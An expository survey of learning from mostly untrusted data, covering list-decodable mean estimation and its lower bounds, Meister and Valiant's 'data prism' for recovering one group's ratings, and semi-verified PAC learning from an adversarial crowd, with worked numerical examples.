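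An adversary with 900,000 forged pictures can do more by arranging them in groups. Suppose each group has at least 50,000 identical pictures, 1,000σ from the origin. There can be at most 18 such groups, and each adds at most r² to the trace, so the total including the clean group is at most 19r². The ellipse has some unnecessary long axes, but it still extends towards the true scene.

The adversary could instead make 500 groups of 1,800 pictures, each group in a direction perpendicular to the others. Each group stretches the ellipse by about 500σ, and together they add about 125r² to the trace. This is more harmful, because a large ellipse lets the clean vectors fit their own noise. But the algorithm accepts an ellipse only if its trace is at most 6r²/α, which is 60r² here. Otherwise, it searches for outliers.

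To do so, it finds, for each point i, the weighted average of all the vectors that gives the lowest loss f_i, with no weight above 2/(αn). This cap means the average must include at least αn/2 = 50,000 vectors. The point's outlier score z_i is how much higher f_i is at this average than at the point's own vector.

A clean picture has a low score because there are 100,000 clean vectors to average. For a picture in a group of 1,800, at most 3.6% of the weight can fall on its own group. The best average is then about 980σ from the picture, while its own vector is about 500σ away, so its score is high.

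The algorithm multiplies each weight c_i by 1 − z_i/z_max, which removes the worst point, and then solves the problem again. It repeats this until the trace is within the limit.

The proof shows that clean points lose little weight. Because the solver's solution is optimal, the trace is at most 2r²/α + (Σ c_i z_i)/λ, so a trace above the limit requires a large total score. The clean points contribute at most αnS(√tr(Y) + r) to that total, which is too little to account for it, so most of the score must come from bad points. Clean points therefore account for at most a fraction α/2 of the removed weight. In the camera example, even if the algorithm removed all million units of weight, the clean pictures would lose at most 50,000 of their 100,000 units.

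Third, the adversary can place forged pictures close to the clean ones. These may be impossible to detect, but they do little damage because they stretch the ellipse in directions where it was already long.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the worst case is very slow. Each round is guaranteed to eliminate at least one point, but possibly no more, so the proof allows up to 950,000 rounds in the camera example, each with a million vectors to optimise.

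### The ellipse theorem

Theorem 2.2 of *Learning from Untrusted Data* states the result. From the untrusted data alone, the algorithm finds an ellipse with trace O(r²/α) that contains a vector w with

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) ≤ O(Sr/√α).

The proof gives explicit constants, 6 for the trace and 18 for the excess loss. It also identifies a suitable w, the weighted average of the clean points' vectors. The learner cannot compute this average without knowing which points are clean, so the theorem only narrows the search.

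The bound combines two kinds of error. First, the penalty can stop the clean vectors from reaching w*. Moving all of them to w* would add at most r² to the trace, and so at most λr² to the objective. Since the solver's solution minimizes the objective, the clean points' total loss there is at most λr² above their loss at w*. Second, the clean vectors partly fit their own noise, so their total loss can be too low by up to αnS(√tr(Y) + r). With the chosen λ and the limit on the trace, both errors are at most of order √α·nSr. Dividing by the remaining clean weight, which is at least αn/2, gives a bound of order Sr/√α.

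The search region shrinks greatly when d is large. The original ball of radius r has trace dr², or 10,000r² for the camera, while the ellipse has trace at most 60r². So at most 60 of the ellipse's 10,000 axes can have half-length r or more. The theorem does not determine which answer in this region is right, but we now need verified data to estimate the answer along far fewer directions.

After one run, the theorem guarantees that some vector in the ellipse is within √(36Sr/√α) of the true mean. For the camera this is about 337σ, whereas averaging 14 verified pictures already gives an error of about 27σ. The constants are probably pessimistic, since the clean vectors ended up only 18σ from the scene in the noiseless calculation. But the bound also grows with r, so it is weaker when the initial guess is poor.

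### From an ellipse to a list

The learner can remove the dependence on r by rerunning the algorithm on smaller regions, provided that every f_i is *κ-strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as (κ/2)‖w‖². The loss ½‖w − x_i‖² satisfies this with κ = 1.

With strong convexity, most of the clean points' vectors end up close to w*, at a distance much smaller than r if r was large. The learner can then divide the vectors into clusters and rerun the algorithm in each one, using the cluster's centre as the origin and a smaller radius. One cluster should contain most of the clean vectors, and its bound depends on the new radius instead of r. The procedure halves the radius each round until it is close to the final error.

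A clustering might split the clean vectors. The adversary controls 90% of the points and can fill the gaps between groups, so there may be no natural place to cut. Charikar and colleagues partition the vectors randomly using a *padded decomposition*. This procedure repeatedly picks a random point and removes everything within a randomly chosen radius, so a cut is unlikely to pass through any particular tight group. Each partition keeps the clean group whole with probability at least 7/8. The learner repeats the procedure many times and gives each data point a vector on which at least half of the runs roughly agree.

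At the end, the learner picks candidates whose surrounding balls do not overlap, each ball containing at least (1 − ε)αn vectors. Only 1/((1 − ε)α) such balls can fit, which limits the length of the list. Theorem 2.3 states that, for any ε up to ½, the list has at most that many candidates and at least one is within

O((S/κ) · √(log(2/α)/(αε)))

of w*. With α = 0.1, setting ε = ½ allows 20 candidates, and ε = 0.05 allows only 10 but makes the bound about three times as large.

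The corollary for means requires only that the covariance is at most σ² in every direction. Given n ≥ d/α untrusted points, the learner can output O(1/α) candidate means, and with high probability the best one has error at most

O(σ√(log(2/α)/α)).

If α is at least 0.51, a single candidate suffices. For the camera, d/α is 100,000 pictures, and the error is 5.5σ times an unspecified constant. The constant matters, because even the explicit bound for a single run stops improving once r falls to about 114σ. An estimate from the fourteen verified pictures alone would have a larger error than that only above about 180,000 dimensions. The list's error does not grow with d, so the method is certain to beat the trusted-only baseline for very large d, but the proof doesn't establish an advantage at d = 10,000.

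The learner can also use this result to separate a mixture of several distributions, by treating any one of them as the clean data and the others as bad. Charikar and colleagues show that this assigns all but a small fraction of the points to the correct group when the groups' means are more than σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if an adversary has added points.

With verified data, the learner can run a tournament to choose an estimate from the list. A later estimator, designed to combine gradients when most of the machines are malicious, uses the verified points directly instead of making a list.

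### When a single verified point is enough

The clustering step can't be used for the many losses that are not strongly convex. Lemma 2.4 covers losses of the form f(w) = φ(w·x), where φ changes no faster than its input. The learner takes one verified point and chooses the vector in the ellipse with the lowest loss on that point.

In general, fitting a high-dimensional vector to one point is useless, because the vector can fit the point's noise. Restricting the vector to the ellipse prevents most of this overfitting. Suppose the noise in x has size at most σ_q in every direction, measured by its q-th moment for some q ≥ 2. Then, across the whole ellipse at once, the verified point's loss typically differs from the average loss f̄ by at most about σ_q√(2 tr(Y)). With the theorem's trace, this bound is of order σ_q r/√α, compared with σ_q r√d over the original ball.

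Charikar and colleagues mention one such problem, finding the direction of a mean, with the loss −w·x and the constraint ‖w‖ ≤ r. Suppose the mean is 20σ long in 10,000 dimensions. The noise in a single verified point is about 100σ long, so the point is about 79° away from the mean. Now suppose the ellipse has 60 axes of half-length r and zero width in all other directions, and the mean lies in the span of those axes. Only the noise in those 60 dimensions matters, and it is about 7.7σ long. The vector in the ellipse that minimizes the loss on the verified point is then about 21° from the mean.

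The exact guarantee is that the excess loss is below

C(S + tσ_q)r/√α

except with probability at most t^(−q), where C is a fixed constant. The learner can choose any t, but a smaller chance of failure comes with a weaker bound. If only second moments are bounded (q = 2), a failure probability of 1% requires t = 10. With fourth moments (q = 4), t = 3.2 is enough.

This probability is over the draw of the one verified point. If that point is unusual, the estimate may be bad, and there is no second verified point to check it against. Collecting more untrusted data does not reduce this risk. As with choosing from a list, the guarantee also fails if the adversary knew the verified point before planting the bad data.

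The bound also applies to average loss rather than distance from w*. If two distant vectors have nearly equal losses, the lemma doesn't ensure that the learner finds the right one. When r/√α is large, the bound may exceed the loss of a trivial answer. In the direction example, the excess loss is at most 2r‖μ‖, so the guarantee is useful only if ‖μ‖ is several times larger than (S + tσ_q)/√α.

In the Gaussian case, a corollary related to Lemma 2.4 covers the squared distance, which does not have the form the lemma itself requires. The learner moves its one verified picture to the nearest point of the ellipse. The expected squared error is then of order σr/√α, compared with σ²d for the unmoved picture, so the move helps when r/√α is much smaller than σd.

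### Where the theorem is empty

Charikar and colleagues also give an example in which their bound is almost uninformative. Points x come from a standard Gaussian, and each has a label y of +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane it is on. The learner uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), a standard smooth penalty for misclassification. Here S is a constant and r probably is too, so the theorem bounds the excess loss by a constant times 1/√α.

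However, the classifier w = 0, which ignores the data, has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Losses can't be negative, so its excess loss is at most 0.69. The theorem's bound is far larger. S is at least ½ here, so with the explicit constant of 18 and r = 1, the bound is at least 9 even when all the data are clean, and at least 28 at α = 0.1.

Neither better constants nor a smaller search region would make the theorem's bound useful here. At w = 0, the average gradient has length 0.40, so no vector of length r can reduce the loss by more than 0.40r. The bound has the form Sr/√α, which is at least 0.5r even if the constant is 1. Both quantities are proportional to r, so the bound exceeds the largest possible reduction however small r is. In mean estimation, the signal can be hundreds of times larger than S because the true mean may be very far from the origin, but in this classification problem the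 signal in the gradients is smaller than the noise.

The list theorem does not help either, because it requires strongly convex losses and each logistic loss is constant in every direction perpendicular to its x.

### What no method can achieve

Section 7 of the paper proves limits that apply to every algorithm, however slow, and to any amount of untrusted data. Suppose the learner knows that the clean distribution is Gaussian and that its covariance is at most some matrix Σ₀, but knows neither the mean nor the exact covariance. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of Σ₀ in its k-th widest direction. With at most 2^(k−1) candidates, the best one has, with probability at least one half, an error of at least

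(σ_k/4) · log(1/α)/√(1 + log(1/α)).

In the proof, the adversary makes the untrusted dataset look like a Gaussian cloud centred at zero. A fraction α of this cloud could be a narrower Gaussian with a different mean. At α = 0.1, if the cloud has width σ in k directions, the narrower Gaussian's mean could be anywhere within 1.27σ of the centre in those directions, and its position cannot be determined from the untrusted data. This region has room for at least 2^k well-separated means, so a list of half that many candidates misses at least half of them.

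The result explains why S depends on the worst direction. If the noise is large in 21 directions and tiny in all others, a learner would need more than 2^20 (about a million) candidates to get an error that reflects the tiny noise.

With verified data, an error below the same threshold still requires at least (k − 2)/log₂(1/α) verified points, by the reduction that guesses verified points from the untrusted data. If the learner in the camera example knows only that the noise is at most σ in every direction, an error below 0.32σ requires at least 3,010 verified pictures, no matter how many untrusted ones there are. Untrusted data can therefore replace most of the verified data for a rough estimate, but for a very accurate one the number of verified points must grow with the dimension.

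Chen and colleagues show, however, that for Gaussians whose covariance is known to be exactly the identity, a learner can make the error arbitrarily small by outputting a longer list. The list's length depends on α and the target error, but not on d.

### How the error depends on α

The 2017 results left a gap between the algorithm's error, which grows like 1/√α up to a logarithmic factor, and the lower bound, which grows only like √log(1/α). At α = 0.01, these two expressions equal 10 and 2.1. Charikar and colleagues did not know which rate was closer to the best achievable error. They noted that any improvement on 1/√α would also improve the best efficient methods for separating clusters, which suggested that such an improvement might at least be computationally hard.

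Later that year, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, showed that the best possible error depends on the assumptions about the clean data. They proved the two optimal rates given above, 1/√α for bounded covariance and √log(1/α) for Gaussians with identity covariance. The earlier 2017 algorithm was therefore optimal for bounded covariance up to a logarithmic factor. For distributions with t bounded moments, for even t, the best possible error is proportional to α^(−1/t).

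In their hard example for bounded covariance, every coordinate is independently 1/√(2α) with probability α, the negative of that with probability α, and otherwise zero. At α = 0.1, the nonzero values are ±2.24. The clean points could be those whose seventh coordinate is positive, since they make up a tenth of the data and their covariance is within the bound. Their mean is then 2.24 along the seventh axis. The same is true of every other coordinate, so there are d equally plausible clean sets. A list of fewer than d/2 estimates has an error of at least 1/(2√α), or about 1.6, for at least half of their means.

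A few verified points are enough to solve this example. Under the correct explanation, the seventh coordinate is positive in every verified point, while each other coordinate is positive with probability only one tenth. With d = 10,000 and six verified points, the expected number of wrong coordinates that are positive in all six is 0.01. A learner with verified data can therefore sometimes achieve a lower error than the optimal error for short lists, if the number of verified points can grow slowly with d.

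The 2017 algorithm does no better on Gaussian data, because it uses only averages and variances. Suppose the clean points make up 1% of the data and are 10σ from the rest. They add only about 0.01 × (10σ)² = σ² to the variance in that direction, which the algorithm cannot distinguish from ordinary scatter. But they add about 0.01 × (10σ)⁴ = 100σ⁴ to the fourth moment, which is only 3σ⁴ for a Gaussian. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore search for polynomials of the data with unexpectedly large variance. With polynomials of degree s, their error is about α^(−1/(2s)), but the running time grows like ds/α raised to a power proportional to s. They also show that any *statistical query* algorithm, which uses the data only through approximate averages, has a similar trade-off between accuracy and computation.

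Other researchers developed faster algorithms for the bounded-covariance case. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) replaces the large optimisation problem with repeated filtering. When the data are too spread out along some direction, the method may split them into several overlapping subsets, at least one of which is cleaner than the original set. It runs in roughly n²d/α² time. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) removes the extra logarithm from the error, reducing it to O(σ/√α). It uses O(1/α) candidates and about d/α untrusted points, and for a fixed α its running time is nearly proportional to the dataset's size.

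## Recovering one group's preferences from a mixed dataset

The methods for estimating a mean rely on clean points being close together, but some datasets have no useful distances between points. In a survey of 1,000 products, each customer might give a yes-or-no opinion on only ten, so two customers picked at random usually have no product in common. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2018) ask what a learner can find out from such a survey about one group of customers, such as full-time students, when nobody recorded who belonged to the group.

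Their model has n items, each with a true answer of yes or no. Each reviewer rates a random set of r items. A fraction α of the reviewers are reliable, meaning each of their answers is wrong with probability at most p, independently of the others. The remaining reviewers may answer in any way, and may coordinate to hide what the reliable reviewers think. The learner also gets the true answers for k random items. In the survey, the true answers are the students' opinions, and the learner gets k of them by hiring some students to rate k products. The goal is to answer all n items with at most εn errors, with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner gets no verified data about which reviewers are reliable.

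### How small the group can be

Meister and Valiant prove that a number of verified answers that does not depend on n is enough, given sufficiently many reviewers, whenever

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each reviewer rates ten items and reliable reviewers make no mistakes, reliable reviewers need to make up only slightly more than 1/1,024 of all reviewers. With an error rate of 10%, the threshold is 1/1.8¹⁰, or about 1/357. With an error rate of 30%, it is about 1/29. If each reviewer rates only one item, reliable reviewers must be a majority even when they make no mistakes.

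The threshold comes from comparing the correct pattern of answers with the average pattern. A set of r items has 2^r possible patterns, so the average pattern has a share of 1/2^r of the reviews for that set. A reliable reviewer gets all r answers right with probability at least (1 − p)^r, so the correct pattern has a share of at least α(1 − p)^r. When α is above the threshold, this share is more than 1/2^r, so the correct pattern is more common than average whatever the other reviewers do.

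At the threshold, the unreliable reviewers can erase all information about the true answers. When r = 2 and p = 0.1, the threshold is about 30.9%. The reliable reviewers give the correct pattern 81% of the time, each pattern with one error 9% of the time, and the pattern with two errors 1% of the time. As shares of all reviews, these are 25%, 2.8%, 2.8% and 0.3%. The unreliable reviewers, who are 69.1% of the total, can add 22.2%, 22.2% and 24.7% to the three wrong patterns. Every pattern then has a share of exactly 25%, so the dataset looks the same whatever the true answers are. The unreliable reviewers can also do this at any lower α, because they supply a larger share of the reviews.

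The unreliable reviewers can do this only if they know the true answers and coordinate. Ordinary customers who aren't students would not do so, and a real survey might contain useful information about a group below the threshold, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The usual methods for filling in a sparse table of ratings would probably fail long before this threshold. They assume that a few factors explain the whole table, which makes it a matrix of low rank. But if every row has at most r entries, some matrix of rank r fits all the entries exactly. Meister and Valiant argue that such a method could distinguish at most r groups of reviewers, and so is very unlikely to find a group smaller than 1/r of the reviewers. For r = 10, that limit is a tenth, compared with about a thousandth for their method.

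### Turning reviews into constraints

For each set of r items, the learner counts how often each pattern appears and rules out every pattern with a share of 1/2^r or less. The learner keeps the correct pattern because its share is higher. Since 1/2^r is the average share, at least one other pattern must be at or below it, and the learner always rules out something. The threshold depends only on r, so the learner does not need to know α or p.

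Suppose 1,000 reviewers rated products A and B, 300 of them are students, and students never make mistakes. All 300 students answer yes to both. Of the other 700, 350 answer no to both, 200 answer yes-no and 150 answer no-yes. The cutoff is 250, so the learner rules out yes-no and no-yes. It has not determined whether students answer yes to both or no to both, but it has established that they have the same opinion of A and B.

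The learner then has to solve a *constraint satisfaction problem* by finding an answer sheet that contains none of the ruled-out patterns. Several very different sheets may qualify. For example, if yes-yes and no-no are the only patterns left for every pair of products, the only sheets that fit are all-yes and all-no. One verified answer is enough to choose between them, even with a million products.

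### Optimistic and pessimistic values

In general, the constraints are less simple. Meister and Valiant's algorithm is easiest to follow for r = 2. Each ruled-out pattern gives two implications, one from each item to the other. If the reviews rule out yes-no for A and B, then a yes for A implies a yes for B, and a no for B implies a no for A. So for every pair, at least one of the two possible answers for the first item determines the answer for the second.

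Take five products, and suppose the reviews rule out these patterns for the pairs that include A:

- A yes, B no
- A yes, C yes
- A no, D no
- A yes, E yes

If A is a yes, then B is a yes, and C and E are no. If A is a no, the learner finds out only that D is a yes. Yes is A's *optimistic* value because it determines more of the other answers, and no is its *pessimistic* value. Every other answer is determined by at least one of A's two values, so the optimistic value always determines at least half of them.

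The algorithm starts by assigning every item its pessimistic value, then compares these values with verified answers for randomly chosen items. If they all agree, the assigned values are probably right for nearly all the items. If a tenth of the values were wrong, 29 random checks would all agree less than 5% of the time. If a check disagrees, that item has its optimistic value, and the constraints determine at least half of the other answers. In both cases the algorithm has settled at least half of the items. It repeats this on the rest until fewer than εn/2 remain, and fills those in arbitrarily. For ε = 0.1 this takes at most five rounds.

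The learner gets verified answers for random items from the whole list, so fewer of these items are among the unsettled ones in later rounds. But a given error rate also matters less when fewer items remain. If a tenth of the items remain and the algorithm gets 20% of them wrong, this adds 2 percentage points to the overall error. By accepting higher error rates in later rounds, Meister and Valiant reduce the number of verified answers needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

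In this simple version, one wrong verified answer could make the algorithm treat an item as having its optimistic value when it doesn't, and the algorithm might then fill in half the sheet based on that error. Hired students make mistakes, so in practice it would be better to have several of them rate each verified product.

### From r items to r − 1

For larger r, the algorithm reduces constraints on sets of r items to constraints on sets of r − 1. For example, if r = 3 and the reviews rule out yes-yes-no for A, B and C, then a yes for both A and B implies a yes for C. For every third item, at least one of the four patterns for A and B determines its answer in this way. So one of the four patterns, called the pair's optimistic pattern, determines the answers for at least a quarter of the other items.

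The algorithm now assumes that no pair has its optimistic pattern. This rules out a pattern for every pair, so the problem looks like the r = 2 case. The algorithm goes down one more level, guesses a pessimistic value for each item and checks the guesses against verified answers.

The assumption about pairs may be false, so the algorithm has to be more careful when a check fails. Suppose it assumed that A and B are not both yes, then guessed a no for A, and the verified answer is yes. It now infers a no for B, but this inference depends on the assumption and not on the reviews, so the algorithm checks a sample of such inferences against more verified answers. If they all hold, it accepts the whole batch. If B turns out to be a yes, the pair does have its optimistic pattern, which determines at least a quarter of the other items. The algorithm can trust these implications because they come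 directly from the reviews.

With larger r, the algorithm may need to go through more levels, but it always reaches either a batch of inferences that passes the check or the original constraints. Each pass settles roughly 1/2^r of the remaining items, so the algorithm needs on the order of 2^r passes. Each pass uses up to about 2^r/ε verified answers, because only a small share of them fall among the items that a given pattern determines. The algorithm therefore uses about 4^r/ε verified answers in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

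The algorithm can sample constraints instead of checking all of them. To find an item's optimistic value for r = 2, it can sample a few of the item's partners, and the value that determines most of the sample will probably determine at least 49% of all the items. For fixed r, the running time is therefore proportional to n. But the constant grows very quickly with r, because each lookup at one level requires many lookups at the next. For r = 10, the procedure as written uses more than 10¹⁷ lookups to find one item's pessimistic value.

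### A proof by covering

An anonymous reviewer pointed Meister and Valiant to a shorter argument that needs far fewer verified answers. It uses the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a collection of answer sheets, which is the size of the largest set of items on which every possible pattern of answers appears in the collection. The constraints rule out at least one pattern on every set of r items, so the collection of all sheets that satisfy the constraints has VC dimension less than r.

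The number of such sheets can still grow with n, but many of them are nearly identical. A known theorem about collections with small VC dimension shows that a list of at most

e(r + 1)(4e/ε)^r

sheets is enough for every sheet in the collection to differ from some sheet on the list in at most εn/2 places. The length of this list doesn't depend on n. One of its sheets is close to the truth, and the learner picks the sheet that agrees with the most verified answers. This is hypothesis selection again, so the number of verified answers grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

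For r = 10 and ε = 0.1, the list has up to 7 × 10²¹ sheets, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 50. The number of verified answers is of order

(r·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The table compares the main terms of the two bounds for ε = 0.1, without constants or the dependence on δ.

| Items per reviewer (r) | Group must exceed (no noise) | Linear-time algorithm: 4^r/ε | Covering method: r·log(1/ε)/ε |
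|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 160 | 46 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2,560 | 92 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 10 million | about 230 |

The constants make both numbers much larger. A standard Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a count is far from its average, shows that about 10,000 verified answers are enough for the covering method with r = 10 and δ = 5%. The constants in the linear-time algorithm's pseudocode give a worst case of about 60 billion.

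A learner can always verify all n items and ignore the reviews, so the linear-time guarantee for r = 10 is useful only for lists of far more than 10 million items. The covering method could help with much shorter lists, but it seems to need at least n^r steps, and going through 7 × 10²¹ sheets is infeasible. For r = 2, there are at most about 96,000 sheets, and the method is more realistic. Meister and Valiant leave open whether any algorithm can run in near-linear time with a number of verified answers only polynomial in r.

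The covering method also tolerates a few wrong verified answers, since it counts agreements and doesn't draw conclusions from any single answer.

### How many reviewers it takes

The constraints are reliable only if enough people have rated each set of r items. The 2017 preprint requires about n^r reviewers, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that do not depend on n. The published version replaces r in the exponent with the smallest set size for which α is above the threshold. If 30% of reviewers are reliable and make no mistakes, pairs of items are enough. A reviewer who rates ten items supplies 45 pairs.

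Even pairs require a lot of data. A list of 1,000 products has 499,500 pairs. At α = 0.3, the correct pattern has an expected share of at least 30%, and the cutoff is 25%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,200 reviewers per pair are enough to keep the correct pattern above the cutoff for all pairs with 95% probability. To cover all the pairs, 1.6 billion reviewers who rate two products each would be enough, or about 36 million who rate ten each. For a group of about one in a thousand reviewers, the learner needs sets of ten products, and 1,000 products have about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets.

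The published version shows that far fewer reviewers are enough if the learner can choose which items each reviewer rates, and if the unreliable reviewers' answers to one set don't depend on which other sets the learner asks about. The number of reviewers needed is then nearly proportional to n, because the algorithm consults only that many sets. The second condition matters because the algorithm judges an item's implications from a small sample. An adversary who knew the sample could make the sampled constraints point one way and all the others the opposite way.

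The number of reviewers needed also depends on when the learner asks them. If it asks after it has the verified answers, the number grows polynomially in 1/α and 1/ε. If it asks before, the number grows exponentially, because the learner may have to prepare for each of the 2^k possible outcomes of the verification.

The condition on the adversary is reasonable for a survey, since customers who aren't students have no reason to adapt to the learner's questions. But a learner who reuses an old survey can't choose who rated what. If customers rated random sets of products, Meister and Valiant say the method needs more than n^r customers. The most attractive application, extracting one group's opinions from existing data, therefore needs the most data.

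An earlier method needs fewer reviewers but more work from each. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) tries to find the best βn items on a list with about as many reviewers as items. Up to logarithmic factors, each reviewer rates about 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the learner rates about 1/(βε²). The algorithm fits a low-rank matrix to the ratings so that the reliable reviewers form one large cluster, then uses the learner's own ratings to identify a good cluster. For α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 740,000 ratings per reviewer and 200 by the learner. For a list of 1,000 products, this guarantee is no more practical than the data prism's. Meister and Valiant ask whether one method could use a near-linear number of reviewers while the ratings per reviewer grow only as a power of log(1/α).

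Following chains of implications can reduce the number of reviewers needed. The data prism uses only direct implications, but if A determines B and B determines C, then A also determines C. Meister and Valiant report that for r = 2 and randomly chosen pairs, using chains reduces the number of constrained pairs needed from order n² to order n^(3/2). They doubt that an efficient algorithm could work with fewer than about n^(r/2) constraints, because researchers had not found one even for the case where the constraints are random and a hidden answer sheet satisfies them.

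Later work has made progress on these easier problems. Guruswami, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold*, let an adversary choose which items appear together but keep the rest of each constraint random. With about n^(r/2) constraints, their polynomial-time algorithm finds a sheet that satisfies nearly all of them. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold*, use fewer constraints when these are fully random, but their algorithm takes longer to run. It can output a list of at most 2^(r+2) sheets (64 for r = 4) that includes the hidden one, and a few verified answers could usually narrow the list to one close to the hidden sheet. Neither result covers the data prism, because unreliable reviewers can influence which patterns the learner rules out.

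### Errors the method cannot find

The guarantee allows εn errors, and in general the learner cannot eliminate the last few without verifying nearly everything. Suppose students make up 30% of reviewers, make no mistakes, and like every product except one. The other reviewers can arrange their answers so that, for every pair of products, yes-yes, yes-no and no-yes each have a third of the reviews and no-no has none. The learner can then infer only that students dislike at most one product, because the dataset is the same whichever product they dislike, or if they dislike none. To find the disliked product, the learner has to verify products one by one.

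An all-yes sheet has only one error in this example, so the theorem holds. But a low error rate over the whole list doesn't protect any particular item, and a company that wanted to hide students' dislike of its own product would need only that one error.

The model also assumes that the group has one set of true answers and that its members depart from it independently. If 60% of students like each product the group is said to like, then p = 0.4, and the threshold for r = 10 rises from 1/1,024 to about 1/6. Independence may also fail if science and arts students disagree about the same products, because a student who departs from the majority on one probably departs on the others. The theorem doesn't cover such a group, but the learner could treat the science students alone as the group of interest, with a smaller α and verified answers only from them.

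The method recovers answers only for products that reviewers have rated. To predict students' opinions of a new product, the learner would need a rule based on the product's features. Learning such a rule is closer to the problem in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, where a learner trains a classifier on labels from a mostly malicious crowd.

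## Learning a classifier from a mostly adversarial crowd

Suppose a company wants a spam filter and pays a large online crowd to label messages, but 80% of the crowd are spammers. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2023), Shiwei Zeng and Jie Shen show that the company can still learn an accurate filter if a trusted expert labels a few messages that the company chooses.

### The learner, the crowd and the expert

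PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In PAC learning, examples come from some distribution, and an unknown rule from a known class gives each one its true label. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a classifier that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new examples. If every label is correct, this takes about

m = (K/ε)(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

labelled examples, where K is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the class of rules.

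Zeng and Shen consider *threshold functions*, which compute a score for each example and label it positive if the score is above zero. A simple spam filter might use a weighted sum of 100 features as its score, so d = 100. For this filter, with ε = 1%, δ = 5% and K = 1, the formula gives about 46,000 labels.

The learner can send the same message to many workers. A fraction α of them are honest, and the others may lie in any way and collude. The honest workers' mistakes follow *Massart noise*, which means that an honest worker's probability of error can vary between messages but is never more than η. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to count as honest. Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In their model, anyone who always gets that question wrong counts as an adversary, even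 if the mistake is sincere.

The expert, or *trusted oracle*, labels any message correctly, but the learner should consult the expert rarely.

Without the expert, the learner can do very little. If each message goes to one worker, honest workers never err, and the data are Gaussian, existing methods guarantee an error rate of at most (1 − α) + ε. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 81%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Majority votes don't help either, because the adversaries can win any vote.

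### Asking the expert about split votes

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) solved the problem for honest workers who never make mistakes. An expert labels messages that the crowd disagrees on, and the expert's answers show which workers to drop. Zeng and Shen extend this to honest workers who sometimes make mistakes.

Take α = 0.2 and η = 1%. On any message, wrong answers can come from all the adversaries and about 1% of the honest workers, which is 80.2% of the crowd, or 1 − (1 − η)α in general. If a larger share of the crowd agrees on an answer, it must be right. The learner labels each message as follows:

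1. Ask a random sample of workers.
2. If at least 1 − (1 − η)α/4 of them agree (95% here), accept their answer.
3. Otherwise, ask the expert, drop every worker who disagrees with the expert, and restart the whole algorithm with the remaining crowd.

The cut-off is well above 80.2%, which leaves room for sampling error. If fewer than 95% of the sample agree, then very probably fewer than 97.5% of the whole crowd would agree. So at least 2.5% of the crowd is wrong about this message, whichever answer is correct. Honest workers who made a mistake are at most 0.2% of the crowd, so nearly everyone the learner drops is an adversary. Adversaries can avoid being dropped only by voting with the honest workers, which does no harm.

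The learner gives each new worker the messages that the expert has already labelled and ignores anyone who gets one wrong, so it can drop people without testing the whole crowd.

In the 2017 version, honest workers pass every test, so their share of the crowd can only rise. With Massart noise, each test also removes up to a fraction η of them, and their share rises only if the test removes a larger fraction of the whole crowd. This requires η < (1 − η)α/8, and Zeng and Shen assume η < α/16, which is slightly stricter. At α = 0.2, honest workers must err less than 1.25% of the time on any message, which is a demanding standard for paid crowd workers.

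Each expert label raises the honest share from α to at least

(1 − η)α / (1 − (1 − η)α/8).

Starting from 20%, this is only 20.3%, but after 40 expert labels the share of honest workers is above 70%, and an ordinary majority vote is then reliable. By that point the tests have also removed up to a third of the honest workers. In practice, far fewer expert labels may be needed. If all the adversaries lie about the same message, a single expert label removes them all.

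### Training three classifiers

The learner could now label 46,000 messages by majority vote and train a filter on them. But every majority has to be right, so the number of workers per message would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of messages. Awasthi and colleagues reduce the labeling work with *boosting*, which combines several mediocre classifiers into a better one. Three classifiers with 5% error are enough to reach a final error of 1%, and by the same formula each needs about 6,000 labeled messages.

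1. The learner labels about 6,000 random messages by vote and trains a classifier h₁.
2. It looks for messages that h₁ gets wrong, and trains h₂ on a set in which these make up half the weight.
3. It trains h₃ on messages about which h₁ and h₂ disagree. The final filter takes the majority vote of the three.

If each classifier has error at most p on the kind of data used to train it, the final error is at most 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.7% for p = 5%.

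Since h₁ is wrong about only one message in twenty, the learner has to check many messages in step 2 to find its mistakes. It asks workers about each message one at a time and discards the message as soon as most of the answers so far agree with h₁. If at least 70% of answers are correct, a message that h₁ got right takes at most 2.5 workers on average, and one it got wrong survives with probability at least 4/7. Only the surviving messages and a small random sample go to a full vote.

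This filter uses too few workers per message to detect a split vote, so the learner begins the whole algorithm by holding a full vote on about (1/ε) log(1/δ) random messages. If one of them splits the crowd, the learner asks the expert and restarts. If none does, split votes are probably too rare to spoil the filter.

### The number of questions

Zeng and Shen state the number of expert labels in terms of

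T = log((α − αη)/(α − η)) / log(1/(1 − η)),

which is close to 1/α − 1 when η is very small. Their Theorem 4 says that if η < α/16, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a classifier with error at most ε. It uses O(T) expert labels and, up to logarithmic factors, dT log(1/δ)/(εα²) crowd labels. In the example T is 4.1, so the 40 expert labels calculated above are about ten times T.

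The number of expert labels does not depend on d or ε. For a fixed α and ε below 1/log² d, the number of crowd labels is a constant multiple of m, the number that a learner with perfect labels would need.

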